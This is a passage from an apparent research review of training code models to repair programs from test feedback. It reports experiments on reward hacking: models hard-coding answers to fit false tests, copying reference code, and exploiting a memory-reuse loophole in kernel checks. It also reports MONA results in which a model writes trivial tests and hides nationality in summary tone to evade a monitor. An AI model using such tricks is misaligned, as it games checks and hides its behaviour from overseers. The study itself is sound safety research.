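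| Model | MBPP Pro, independent | MBPP Pro, pass or fail | MBPP Pro, failed tests | HumanEval Pro, independent | HumanEval Pro, pass or fail | HumanEval Pro, failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 80.7 | 98.5 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 77.0 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2 | 48.1 | 67.4 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

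Telling Sonnet only that its code had failed improved its results by 17 and 26 points, apparently because it could find the error without more detail. The same notice made little difference for DeepSeek and Qwen. Adding details of the failed tests improved every model's results by a further 13 to 56 points. The content of the feedback clearly mattered here, unlike in the 2024 results for CodeContests.

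The models are stronger, but the feedback also gave them more new information. The prompts didn't include the tests, and each feedback message showed up to two failed tests with the expected output, taken from the same tests that decided success. Sonnet solved only 36% of the HumanEval Pro exercises in five independent tries and almost all after seeing failed tests, which suggests that many failures came from misunderstanding what the tests required. Yen and colleagues excluded 15 of the original 100 exercises because the tests called a function that the prompt never named, but they acknowledge that other defects may remain. A model could also write code that handles only the tests it had seen, although the prompt prohibited this.

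Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, found an even larger effect in a narrower kind of code. They asked Gemini 3 Flash Preview, without further training, to write regular expressions (patterns that match certain strings) from 30 short descriptions. Within four attempts, the model solved 90% of the tasks when the feedback included strings that its pattern had wrongly accepted or rejected, 27% when it got a general request to correct itself, and 23% when it was told only how many tests had failed. It solved 17% with a single attempt.

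Retrying can't explain most of the gap, because the two weaker kinds of feedback also allowed four attempts, although the experiment didn't include independent sampling at an equal budget. But some descriptions were too vague for any programmer to be sure what they meant, such as one asking for a string that "contains 'dog', a character, or a numeral". The counterexamples came from the tests used for grading and showed the model which reading was intended. In a longer run that continued until every pattern passed those tests, seven of the 30 still failed further checks after additional repairs.

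A model can use feedback to learn what a test expects, which is different from working out why a program fails to do what the problem clearly asks. In RLEF's setting, the problem statement usually includes the public test, so the model mostly has to work out why its program fails.

### How much retrying explains

In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) measured retrying separately. They tested thirteen open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters on competition problems from Codeforces and on three kinds of non-coding task: mathematics, language puzzles and grid puzzles. They did not train the models to use feedback.

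Each model had up to ten attempts. In one condition, it saw its previous attempt but received no feedback. In the others, a teacher, either a second copy of the model or a different model, wrote advice after each failure. On Codeforces, the teacher could see the test results. Retrying without feedback raised the share of problems solved by 17.8 percentage points. Advice from a copy of the same model raised it by 23.8 points, and advice from the best teacher raised it by 35.1.

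Retrying without any feedback produced half of the largest gain on Codeforces, and between 43% and 56% on the other three tasks. The comparison also favors the teachers, because the researchers picked the best one for each model after seeing the results. The difference between retrying and using the model's own advice is more relevant to a repair loop, where no stronger model supplies ideas. On Codeforces, that difference was six points.

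Giving the teacher extra information made little difference on Codeforces. In a separate test with four Gemma models, teachers that could see a correct solution raised the average success rate over ten turns from 54.7% to only 55.6%. The model receiving the advice mattered far more than the teacher, accounting for 77% to 97% of the variation in improvement across the four tasks. This suggests that training could improve how well models use feedback, but Cupiał and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to models trained to use it.

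### Why models repeat failed programs

A repair loop can also hurt results by keeping the failed program in the model's context. In the *Seq@K* experiments, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised programs were identical to the program that had just failed. The figure was 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and zero for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one of the exercises with a missing function name, the feedback showed the name the tests were calling. Sonnet renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen submitted the same program three times, then described the mismatch as a copying error in the prompt and kept the old name.

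Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this tendency in very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and no training on repair. One part of the work concerned tool calls, and the other concerned repairing Python programs from MBPP. For a failed program $a$, a history $C$ and an error message $o$, the measure is

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o).$$

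$G$ is positive if the record of a failure makes the model less likely to write the same program again. It was negative for every model in both parts. On average, recording the failure multiplied the odds of each token of the failed text by about 2.8.

Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment that didn't reveal whether the program had worked. The models were still much more likely to repeat the program, so most of the effect came from having its text in the history. In program repair, the real error message made the models slightly less likely to repeat the program, but the opposing effect of having its text in the history was typically about 60 times as strong.

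Replacing the failed program with a short description of the failure reversed the result for program repair. Telling the model not to repeat failed actions didn't help when tested on tool calls. Deleting the failure and starting again didn't help either, because a model that always picks the most likely token writes the same thing given the same input. Independent sampling avoids this only because it includes some randomness.

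The measure concerns repetition rather than success. The failed programs in this experiment were correct solutions with one small error added, so a good repair would also share most of their text. Gumaan warns against extrapolating from these six small models to larger ones. In the *Seq@K* work, which offers a partial check, replacing earlier attempts with a summary changed success by only 1.8 points on MBPP Pro and 0.5 on HumanEval Pro.

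The copying tendency suggests another explanation of RLEF's results. If an untrained model often repeats its failed program, training can improve the repair loop just by teaching the model to write a different one. That would make successive programs less similar and raise the score at an equal budget, even if the model used the test results no better than before. But this wouldn't explain why unrelated feedback lowers the trained model's score.

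### Test results the model predicts itself

In April 2026, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, replaced test results with the model's own predictions. Their method, Self-RLEF, concerns code and models trained on repair. It has three steps:

1. The model writes a program.
2. In a separate prompt for each public test, the model works through the program and predicts its output. It can't see the expected output at this stage, so it can't just copy the right answer.
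3. The model sees the expected and predicted outputs together, and either submits the program or writes a new one. If it writes a new one, the loop returns to the second step.

To teach the models to predict outputs, Maimon and colleagues recorded real programs as they ran and had another model turn the records into plain-language explanations. The models were trained first to imitate these explanations and then with reinforcement learning, which gave +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. During repair training, the models received real test results, because early predictions might have been so unreliable that the models would learn to ignore them. Predictions replaced the real results only after training. The finished system allowed up to nine repairs, although the models had been trained with only one.

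A 7-billion-parameter model correctly predicted the outputs of its own programs 76.5% of the time on LiveCodeBench problems and 68.4% of the time on CodeContests problems. A version of Code World Model was correct 86.5% and 80.2% of the time, respectively. The researchers report that repair based on these predictions helped in every configuration they tested, with a relatively small loss compared with running the tests.

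Self-RLEF shows that a repair loop can help without any new information from outside. The problem statement contains the public tests, so a model that reasons carefully enough could work out the results without running its program. Feedback on public tests may therefore help partly by saving the model that work. This would also explain why Sonnet gained so much from being told only that its attempt had failed.

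It doesn't show whether the models make targeted repairs. The model also decides when to stop, so it could benefit just by recognizing bad programs and trying again. The simulation takes extra computation, which a comparison based on the number of programs doesn't count. Replacing the predictions with ones from an unrelated program would show whether the repairs depend on the predictions' content.

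### Weighing the two answers

RLEF's models appear to both use test results and just try again. The best evidence for targeted repair is that their success rate fell when they were given feedback about another problem. Their large advantage over independent sampling on CodeContests appeared only after training, which fits targeted repair but could also come from less copying and more varied attempts. The 70B model also got better at writing independent programs, which explains another part of its gain. There is no published figure for how much each cause contributed.

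The evidence from other models is also mixed. Retrying alone gave half of the largest gain on Codeforces, and detailed feedback hardly helped the older Llama models. Detailed feedback helped a great deal in the *Seq@K* and regular-expression experiments, but there it also revealed requirements that the models couldn't have known. These results don't show how much a particular trained model relies on the test results.

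An experiment on single repairs could answer that question. It would start with several hundred failed programs that the model wrote for new problems, along with their feedback. For each one, the model would write 16 new programs in each of four conditions:

- It sees only the problem.
- It sees the problem, the failed program and a bare notice of failure.
- It also sees the true test results.
- It sees test results from a different failed program for the same problem.

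A program would count as correct if it passed private tests that never appear in the feedback. Because each repair is a single step, early stopping can't affect the comparison. Each condition should use its own best temperature, so that independent sampling isn't at a disadvantage.

The gap between the second and third conditions measures targeted repair. The fourth condition shows what kind of information the model uses. It gives the model the real test inputs and expected outputs, but the reported outputs and errors come from another program. If the model does as well with this feedback as with the true results, it is learning what the tests expect and ignoring what its own program did.

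Running the experiment before and after training would show what the model learned. Suppose the success rates in the first three conditions were 20%, 22% and 25% before training and 26%, 30% and 41% after it. Of the 16-point gain in repair with true feedback, six points would come from better programming in general, two from better use of the failed program, and eight from better use of the test results. COBALT already stores failed programs and their feedback as prompts for a single new attempt, so a lab could reuse its data format with little change.

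## What happens when tests are wrong or can be gamed

A model that has learned to follow test results may also follow them when they are wrong. If it changes a program to satisfy faulty feedback and makes the program worse at the real task, this is called *in-context reward hacking*, and it involves no change to the model's weights. A repair loop can also produce ordinary reward hacking, which happens during training when a model finds a way to earn reward without doing the task and the algorithm reinforces it.

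*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected version of a software engineering benchmark, describes tests that reject reasonable solutions. Examining strong agents' failures exposed 39 flawed tasks that a check of the task materials had missed. Models can also write wrong tests, because a model that reads buggy code may treat the bug as intended behavior. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), the number of these misguided tests grew over repeated refinement by an average of 32 when the model worked from buggy code and by 18 when it worked from a description of the function.

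### Swapping two expected outputs

To test how models respond to false tests, Chen and colleagues altered 184 of the problems they had held out from COBALT's training. In each problem, they swapped the expected outputs of two public tests with different answers. For example, if the original tests labeled 0 as not prime and 2 as prime, the altered tests labeled 0 as prime and 2 as not prime. The private tests stayed correct. After each program, they showed the model one public test that the program had failed, for up to eight rounds.

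Two of the four public tests for each problem were false, although the setting is described as one where a few tests are wrong and most are right. A correct program passes the two true tests and fails the two false ones, so every failure message it receives is false. The right response is to submit the same program again, although that would waste an attempt in an ordinary repair loop.

The table gives the percentage of programs that passed the private tests.

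| Model | Before feedback | After 1 round | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2 | 25.5 | 25.0 |
| R1-Distill 8B, single-turn training | 36.3 | 35.9 | 35.3 |
| R1-Distill 8B, single-turn then COBALT | 40.3 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, single-turn training | 43.4 | 41.0 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, single-turn then COBALT | 47.0 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 |
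| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 |

False tests lowered the accuracy of all six models in the main comparison, which were the two untrained models, the two trained with COBALT, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two versions with only single-turn training also lost accuracy. False tests removed most of COBALT's advantage over single-turn training. For R1-Distill, a four-point lead disappeared, and for Qwen3, the lead shrank from 3.6 points to 0.8.

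Claude lost the most accuracy, although it improves over several turns when the tests are correct. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 71.4% after one round to 79.7% after two, then fell to 73.4% after three. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 tends to fit its program to the latest message and then undo the change when a correct test fails, while Claude's errors more often build on one another.

### Three ways to satisfy a false test

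Chen and colleagues read 50 examples of these failures and found three kinds.

*Hard coding* means adding a special case for a test's input. In one example, the program had to check whether a number is prime, and one of the two false tests expected "True" for 0. The model added a line that returns "True" when the input is 0. It had already changed the program to reject 2, apparently to satisfy the other false test. Comments in the code describe both changes as adjusting to the feedback.

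In *logic overfitting*, the model adds a rule that looks general but exists only to fit the test. In one problem, the input is a list containing each number from 1 to $N$ once, and the task is to find the best way to rearrange it in pairs. The test paired the list "2 2", which breaks the problem's rules, with the false answer "1 1". The model added a step that shifts every number so that the smallest becomes 1. This satisfies the false test and doesn't change valid input, where the smallest number is always 1.

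With *semantic drift*, the program starts solving a different problem. In one task, a shopper can steal one item from his cart for each second that the cashier spends on another item, and the program must find the least he can pay. A false test had three items that take no time to scan, with prices of 1, 10 and 100, and expected the answer 0. The correct answer is 111, because he can't steal anything. The model removed its check for this case and allowed the shopper to skip the checkout, so the new program prints 0 for every input.

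GPT-5 then sorted the full set of failures into these categories and agreed with the human labels on 47 of the 50 examples. Its instructions stated that the coding model had wrongly accepted a false test, so the agreement is only about which kind of failure occurred. The table shows the counts for the two smaller models.

| Model | Hard coding | Overfitting | Drift | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
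| R1-Distill 8B | 9 | 26 | 25 | 1 | 61 |
| After single-turn training and COBALT | 40 | 70 | 82 | 4 | 196 |
| With false tests added to training | 23 | 45 | 45 | 6 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 73 | 67 | 89 | 0 | 229 |
| After single-turn training and COBALT | 435 | 171 | 249 | 0 | 855 |
| With false tests added to training | 15 | 6 | 64 | 0 | 85 |

Hard coding accounts for just over half the failures of the trained Qwen3 model. Chen and colleagues call it relatively rare, which is true of most of the models they tested.

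Training roughly tripled the number of failures for R1-Distill and nearly quadrupled it for Qwen3. Failures are counted by turn, not as a rate per problem, and each model wrote 16 episodes per problem, any of which can include several failures. GPT-5 had more failures than Claude (879 versus 698), but on about half as many problems (30 versus 57).

A turn counts only if the new program passes the false test it was shown and all the true public tests. Models that program better meet the second condition more often, so some of the increase may reflect better programming. The loss in accuracy changed less. Over eight rounds, R1-Distill lost 5.2 points before training and 5.0 after, while Qwen3 lost 4.0 before and 5.5 after. Some of the counted changes may do no harm on the private tests, like the shifting step in the list problem. The private tests also can't detect a hard-coded wrong answer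 unless they include that input.

The counts also don't show which stage of training was responsible, because the models with only single-turn training weren't included in them. But those models lost only 1.0 and 2.8 points, which suggests that practice at repair, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made models more willing to follow a false test.

### Adding false tests to training

COBALT stores its training histories in advance, so Chen and colleagues could add false tests with little extra work. They swapped outputs in 4,327 training problems, ran the last program in each stored history on the altered tests, and replaced the feedback with the false result. This produced 6,417 extra examples for R1-Distill and 6,894 for Qwen3, about a third of the enlarged training sets. The reward still came from the correct tests, so a model earned it by keeping a correct program or fixing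 a faulty one despite the misleading feedback.

The failures fell from 196 to 119 for R1-Distill and from 855 to 85 for Qwen3. On the altered problems, Qwen3 now improved with feedback, from 47.7% to 50.5% after eight rounds. R1-Distill improved from 42.5% to 44.1% after one round and stayed above its starting point for the first four, but had fallen to 40.3% after eight. Its training histories had at most three turns.

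Adding false tests to training had little effect on performance on ordinary problems. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3 scored 37.4% after eight rounds, compared with 38.0% without the false tests, while R1-Distill rose from 31.2% to 32.3%. Both models improved slightly on the unaltered TACO problems. But training and evaluation used the same kind of false test. A model that can solve the problem can often detect a swapped answer easily, and Chen and colleagues did not test subtler errors or an attacker who adapts to the model's defenses.

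### Gaming a correct but incomplete check

A correctness check can also work as intended and still pass code that doesn't do what was asked. While training models to write GPU kernels, Baronio and colleagues saw smaller models copy the PyTorch code they were supposed to replace, include a broken kernel with a fallback to PyTorch, or inherit the reference program under a new name. All of these give the right output, so they passed. The stronger QwQ-32B sometimes rewrote only the simple operations and left the computationally intensive ones to PyTorch.

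They attribute this partly to the difficulty of the task. If a model can't write a working kernel, copies may be the only attempts that earn any reward, and GRPO's normalization then magnifies that reward, as it does for any rare success.

The credit rule affects how many attempts a faulty reward reinforces. A copy that runs at PyTorch's speed scores 1.3 under Kevin's reward, and with a discount of 0.4, the attempt before it receives 0.52 in credit for leading to it. Rewarding each attempt only for its own result would reinforce only the copy, while rewarding the final outcome would reinforce the entire episode if the copy came last.

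Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger starting model and added rules that give a reward of 0 to any kernel containing forbidden PyTorch operations or code typical of these tricks. They also fixed a flaw in the test software, which ran the reference program first. A kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass by reusing the memory that held the correct output. They removed this loophole by running the kernel first. Reward rules like these take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they catch only tricks that someone has already noticed.

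### Newer models

Most later evidence comes from a related experiment. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests so that no program could satisfy both the tests and the problem description, and told models to follow the description. Any program that passed the altered tests therefore violated the instructions. Unlike in COBALT's experiment, the models could read all the tests and sometimes edit them.

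GPT-5 passed 2.9% of LiveCodeBench problems that had one false test, but 76% of the equivalent SWE-bench tasks, which involve real codebases. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average violation rate on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. It also raised honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

The instructions had a much larger effect. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests instead of telling it to pass them all. On the SWE-bench tasks, giving it a way to request human help lowered its rate from 54% to 9%. The model in COBALT's loop has no such option, since it must submit another program every time.

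The closest study of late-2026 models in a repair loop is *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), which allowed three submissions on LiveCodeBench problems with one false test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 changed its program to fit the false test in 43% of runs, compared with 5.6% for Opus 5.5 and 3.3% for Haiku 5.5. Haiku is the smallest of the three, so resistance to false tests doesn't simply increase with capability.

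Other measurements vary just as much between models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives hacking rates on impossible coding problems of 37.5% for that model and 45% for Opus 4.6. A prompt discouraging hacks lowered these rates to 20% and 37.5%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined apparent passes on the original SWE-Bench Pro, where most tests are sound, and classed 73% of Claude Fable 5's and 68% of GPT-5.6 Sol's as violations. The figures for their successors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, were 11% and 0%. Developers can evidently reduce this behavior a great deal between releases, but these figures cover many kinds of gaming and don't show how the newer models respond to a false failure message.

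### Recognizing a false message and resisting it

A model may satisfy an incorrect test because it believes the test is correct, or because it thinks passing is what counts. The comments in the prime-number program suggest the second, since they describe treating 0 as prime as a special case added to satisfy the feedback. The August 2026 essay *why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro cheats depends on its beliefs about oversight, how capable the grader is, and whether partial success earns points. Simple confusion about the task doesn't easily explain this pattern.

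Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, tested more directly whether models act on information they can recognize as false. They gave five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, buggy Python programs with a confident but wrong diagnosis of the bug. When asked to judge the diagnosis, the models usually said it was wrong. When asked to repair the program, they made more errors with the wrong diagnosis than with a correct one, and the open models did worse than with no diagnosis. In a follow-up with five rounds of wrong advice, the models also saw true failing tests but became no better at resisting the advice. The follow-up included only problems where the advice had already led to worse repairs, so it overstates how persistent the effect would be on a typical problem. The false information was also given as an instruction, which models may be more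 likely to follow than a test result.

### How much a failed test should count

How far a model should trust a failure message depends on how often the tests are wrong. Let $q$ be the chance that a program is correct before the test runs, $e$ the chance that the test is false, and $d$ the chance that an incorrect program fails it. A correct program fails only if the test is false, so

$$P(\text{program correct} \mid \text{test failed}) = \frac{q e}{q e + (1-q)\,d}.$$

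Suppose 80% of a model's programs are correct, every program fails the false tests, and incorrect programs also fail half of the true ones. If 1% of tests are false, a program that fails a test has a 7% chance of being correct, so the model should usually revise it. If half the tests are false, as in COBALT's experiment, the chance is 73%. The chance also rises with the model's accuracy. If 99% of its programs are correct and only 1% of tests are false, a program that fails a test has a 66% chance of being correct, so the model should treat the test as the more likely error.

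In ordinary repair training, nearly every public test is correct, so $e$ is close to zero and a failed test almost always means a faulty program. If the private tests agree with the public ones, final-outcome rewards, own-result rewards and later-success credit all reward the model for following the failure message, and none gives it an incentive to learn when that message is wrong. Incorrect tests in the training data create that incentive, as long as the reward comes from correct tests.

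Chen and colleagues measured how often the Qwen3 model's next program passed the test in the message, to see whether the model had learned to tell true tests from false ones. A problem counts as "solvable" if at least a quarter of its sampled episodes contained a correct program.

| Problems | Training | True tests followed | False tests followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | COBALT | 65.3% | 15.4% |
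| All | COBALT with false tests | 51.5% | 2.1% |
| Solvable | COBALT | 74.8% | 13.5% |
| Solvable | COBALT with false tests | 74.4% | 1.6% |

On solvable problems, the model followed true tests as often as before and almost stopped following false ones, so it had become better at telling them apart. Across all problems, the rates at which it followed true and false tests fell by almost the same number of points, which could mean that it had just become less responsive to tests. Chen and colleagues also read 50 episodes in which the model failed to follow a true test. It usually tried to use the feedback but wrote a bad repair, though in nine episodes it wrongly treated the test as suspect.

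The drop in RLEF's success rate with unrelated error messages shows that the models respond to what the messages say, but it doesn't show that they judge the messages well. A model that recognized the messages as irrelevant could have ignored them and done about as well as with a bare notice of failure. Robustness in COBALT's experiment doesn't prove good judgment either, because a model that habitually resubmits its old program would also look robust.

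Passing tests can mislead a model too. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) examined probabilistic programs with statistical errors that ordinary unit tests don't detect. Models fixed 36% of these programs without feedback, but only 27% when told that every unit test had passed. With feedback from a check that could detect the errors, they fixed 46%.

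## Whether rewards for each attempt are process supervision

A test measures what a finished program does and shows little about how the model arrived at it. Some AI safety researchers have proposed supervising the process behind an answer instead, partly because a model can learn to game a measure of results. Rewarding every repair attempt gives the model several scores before the episode ends, which may count as process supervision, depending on the definition. Researchers have used the term for several things that don't always occur together.

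### Where the term comes from

In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought place machine learning systems on a spectrum from outcome-based, where an algorithm optimizes the whole system for its final results, to process-based, where people divide a task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly. If nobody looks at how well something works, they argue, the main way to judge it is by "whether it's structurally the right thing to do". In one of their examples, programmers expect an algorithm to work because they have reasoned about what each function and line does. Running the program on tests would instead give them evidence about outcomes.

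Stuhlmüller and Byun credit any new ideas mainly to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Later that year, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a language task, using school math problems. One version of their 70-billion-parameter model learned from its own solutions that ended in a correct answer, and a second learned to imitate human solutions step by step. They got the final answer wrong about equally often (23.5% and 22.3%). But when the final answer was correct, the reasoning contained a mistake 19.8% of the time for the first version and 11.4% for the second. These last two rates are uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. They fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if only mistakes that both raters found are counted, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if every mistake that either found is counted.

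Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI then collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to harder math problems. Each label was positive, negative or neutral. Labelers could mark a step neutral if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion, so the labels covered more than correctness. The researchers used them to train a reward model that ranks solutions. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems when choosing among many solutions to each. In a smaller, controlled comparison, reward models trained on step labels also beat those trained on final results. The researchers didn't use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show what happens when a model trains against the reward model's scores.

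### Four questions in one term

In Lightman and colleagues' work, a person reads one line of reasoning at a time and judges whether that line is correct and sensible. This arrangement settles four separate questions:

- How fine is the unit of reward? It could be an episode, an attempt or a single line of reasoning.
- Does the judgement concern the method or the result?
- Do later results count toward the reward for earlier steps?
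- Who or what makes the judgement? It could be a person, a learned model or a set of tests.

Feedback can be as fine-grained as in process supervision and still depend only on the final result. Uesato and colleagues trained an "outcome-supervised" reward model with a label after every step, but each label recorded only whether the final answer was correct. They also point out that a person who rates individual steps might just defer to how those steps turned out.

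In work on repair loops, Baronio and colleagues call a reward rule "outcome-based" if it gives every attempt the best score in the episode. Chen and colleagues label training objectives "outcome" or "stepwise" and list both COBALT and μCode as stepwise. Their labels identify the unit of reward but not whether the method is being judged.

### An attempt as a step

A footnote by Uesato and colleagues supports calling an own-result reward process supervision. They write that the distinction between process and outcome supervision applies to any sequence of actions, where people can supervise either the resulting outcomes or each action. In a repair loop, each action is a complete program, and an own-result reward scores each one individually.

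*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines a step as ending when the model gets a reward or a response from its environment that it can take into account. Execution feedback is such a response, so by this definition, too, each attempt is one step.

Own-result rewards also bring one of the main benefits that Lightman and colleagues see in process supervision, which is easier credit assignment.

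### A passed test as a result

Within an attempt, however, COBALT doesn't evaluate individual steps. It tests only the final program, and every token in the attempt, including the reasoning, gets the same advantage. If the model misreads the problem, makes a second mistake that cancels out the first, and ends up with a correct program, training reinforces both mistakes. Uesato and colleagues measured the same kind of failure in math by counting correct answers with faulty reasoning.

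If the model gets only one attempt, the reward for that attempt's own result equals the reward for the final outcome, so it would count as outcome supervision. Allowing a second attempt doesn't change what the first attempt's score measures.

In some loops, the extra scores add no information. In RLEF and μCode, the model gets another attempt only if its last program failed a public test, so the final result and the number of attempts determine the pass-or-fail score of every program in the episode. An own-result reward distributes this information differently, which may make training easier. The step labels in Lightman and colleagues' dataset do add information, because they show the first error in a wrong solution. Partial credit for tests passed also adds some, but it still concerns what the program does.

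Rewarding each attempt is therefore better described as more frequent outcome supervision. Each attempt gets its own reward, which is the argument for calling it process supervision, but the score measures the attempt's test results. Process supervision would require examining the work inside an attempt. Wang and colleagues mention a method that does this, CodePRM, which trains a reward model on records of running programs so that it can score intermediate reasoning steps.

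### The four questions applied to six methods

The table leaves out small penalties, such as RLEF's for responses without valid code.

| Method | Unit with its own score | What the score measures | Do later results count for earlier attempts? | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLEF | Episode | Whether the last program is correct | Yes, in full | Public and private tests |
| μCode | Attempt | How likely the program is to be correct | No | A verifier trained on test results |
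| COBALT | Attempt | Mostly how many tests the program passes | No | Tests, plus rules about format and reasoning |
| VeRPO | Attempt and episode | Tests passed and eventual success | Partly, through the episode's score | Tests |
| Kevin | Attempt | Correctness and speed | Yes, at a discount | Tests, timing and rules against known tricks |
| MURPHY | Attempt | Share of tests passed | Yes, from the best or average repair | Tests |

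Five of the six methods score individual attempts, and all six mainly judge results. Two also consider, to a small extent, how the model reached the result, though neither checks whether its reasoning makes sense. Kevin gives no reward to a kernel that contains forbidden PyTorch operations, even if its output is correct, and COBALT adjusts the reward slightly for the length and style of the reasoning.

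μCode can use a program from a late turn as the training target for the first turn, but the failed attempt before that program still gets no credit, so the answer for μCode remains "no".

Jain and colleagues distinguish μCode's verifier from the process reward functions that researchers typically use in multi-turn reinforcement learning. They say the verifier has the advantages of ignoring earlier turns and learning from labels based on actual test results. Neither advantage concerns the difference between method and result, and Lightman and colleagues' reward model also learned from labels, though those came from people. Jain and colleagues seem to have in mind models that estimate later success from the history so far, much like a value function. Their contrast is good evidence that μCode ignores earlier and later turns, but it doesn't settle whether scoring each program is process supervision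 in the older sense.

### Two safety arguments

Researchers have given two safety arguments for process supervision, and they depend on different answers to the four questions. One is that process supervision rewards reasoning people understand and endorse. Lightman and colleagues say it "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought", whereas a good outcome is only a proxy for good behavior. This argument applies only when the reward depends on a judgement of the method, so it doesn't support rewards based only on test results.

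The other concerns tampering, in which a model corrupts the source of its own reward. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained on users' total satisfaction, which could get more reward by influencing users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If each action is rewarded only by the users' evaluation of that action, changing their future preferences doesn't increase the reward for the action that changed them. This argument requires that later results not count toward earlier steps. Own-result rewards meet that condition, even though they are outcome supervision.

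Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built a training method around this second argument. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action with the highest sum of current and expected future rewards. MONA favors the action

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \left[r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)\right],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually follows. The model can therefore still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

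The MONA paper describes the difference in terms of control incentives. A model has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and that thing affects the reward for the action. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the model an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while MONA limits this incentive to the current step.

In a repair loop, the first program affects the feedback, which affects the second program and its score. An own-result reward excludes the second score from the first program's reward, so training gives the first attempt no direct incentive to improve the second. Later-success credit and final-outcome rewards provide that incentive. Kevin's discount of 0.4 weakens it but does not remove it. If a trick in one attempt raises the next kernel's score by 1, it still increases the first attempt's reward as long as it lowers the current score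 by less than 0.4.

By the same arithmetic, Kevin's reward gives credit to a broken kernel that leads to a fast one. This credit depends only on a higher score following, so the algorithm can't distinguish a useful experiment from a setup for cheating.

### MONA's programming experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a two-step task in which Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then wrote a program to solve it. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Because the model was already good at such problems, the prompts told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement.

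For the first reward, a fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash gave each test 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output was correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The second reward was the share of the model's own tests that its program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The first reward had a tenth of the weight of the second, and by design it did not measure how well the tests covered the problem.

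The researchers ran ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA with ten random seeds each. Both used the same rewards, but ordinary reinforcement learning also gave the test-writing step credit for the program's later score. Suppose the model's program would pass 70% of the tests if the model wrote careful ones, and all of them if it wrote trivial ones. Both sets can get a perfect rating, in which case, ignoring the length penalty, ordinary reinforcement learning gives 0.3 more credit for the trivial tests, while MONA gives the same credit for both.

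After 300 to 400 training steps, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was already writing narrower tests. For a problem that asked for a program to capitalize the first and last letters of every word in a string, its ten tests were nine single words and an empty string. A model trained with MONA also tested single letters and whole sentences, though both sets contained some wrong answers.

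The gaming was obvious after about 500 steps. On a list-sorting problem, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same test ten times, with the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. A correct program would also have passed these tests, but it would have been eight characters longer, lowering the reward by 0.016. Later in training, the model settled on repeating one test ten times and writing a program that returned a constant.

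Ordinary reinforcement learning earned more of the measured reward, but MONA produced programs that did better on held-out tests. Both methods used the same rewards, so this is good evidence that passing credit back to the first step caused the trivial tests. MONA removed the pressure to write easy tests but didn't reward thorough ones, so a model that wrote trivial tests from the start might have continued to do so.

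### Local updates with credit from later

Training on one step at a time doesn't help if the reward for that step already includes later results. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a simulated loan decision. The model summarized an application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

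When the approval came from a model that rated the summary, MONA led to decisions that didn't depend on nationality. The researchers then based the approval on results, giving each summary to a frozen model and rewarding the trained model according to the frozen model's decision. The trained model began to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, even though each update still covered only one step.

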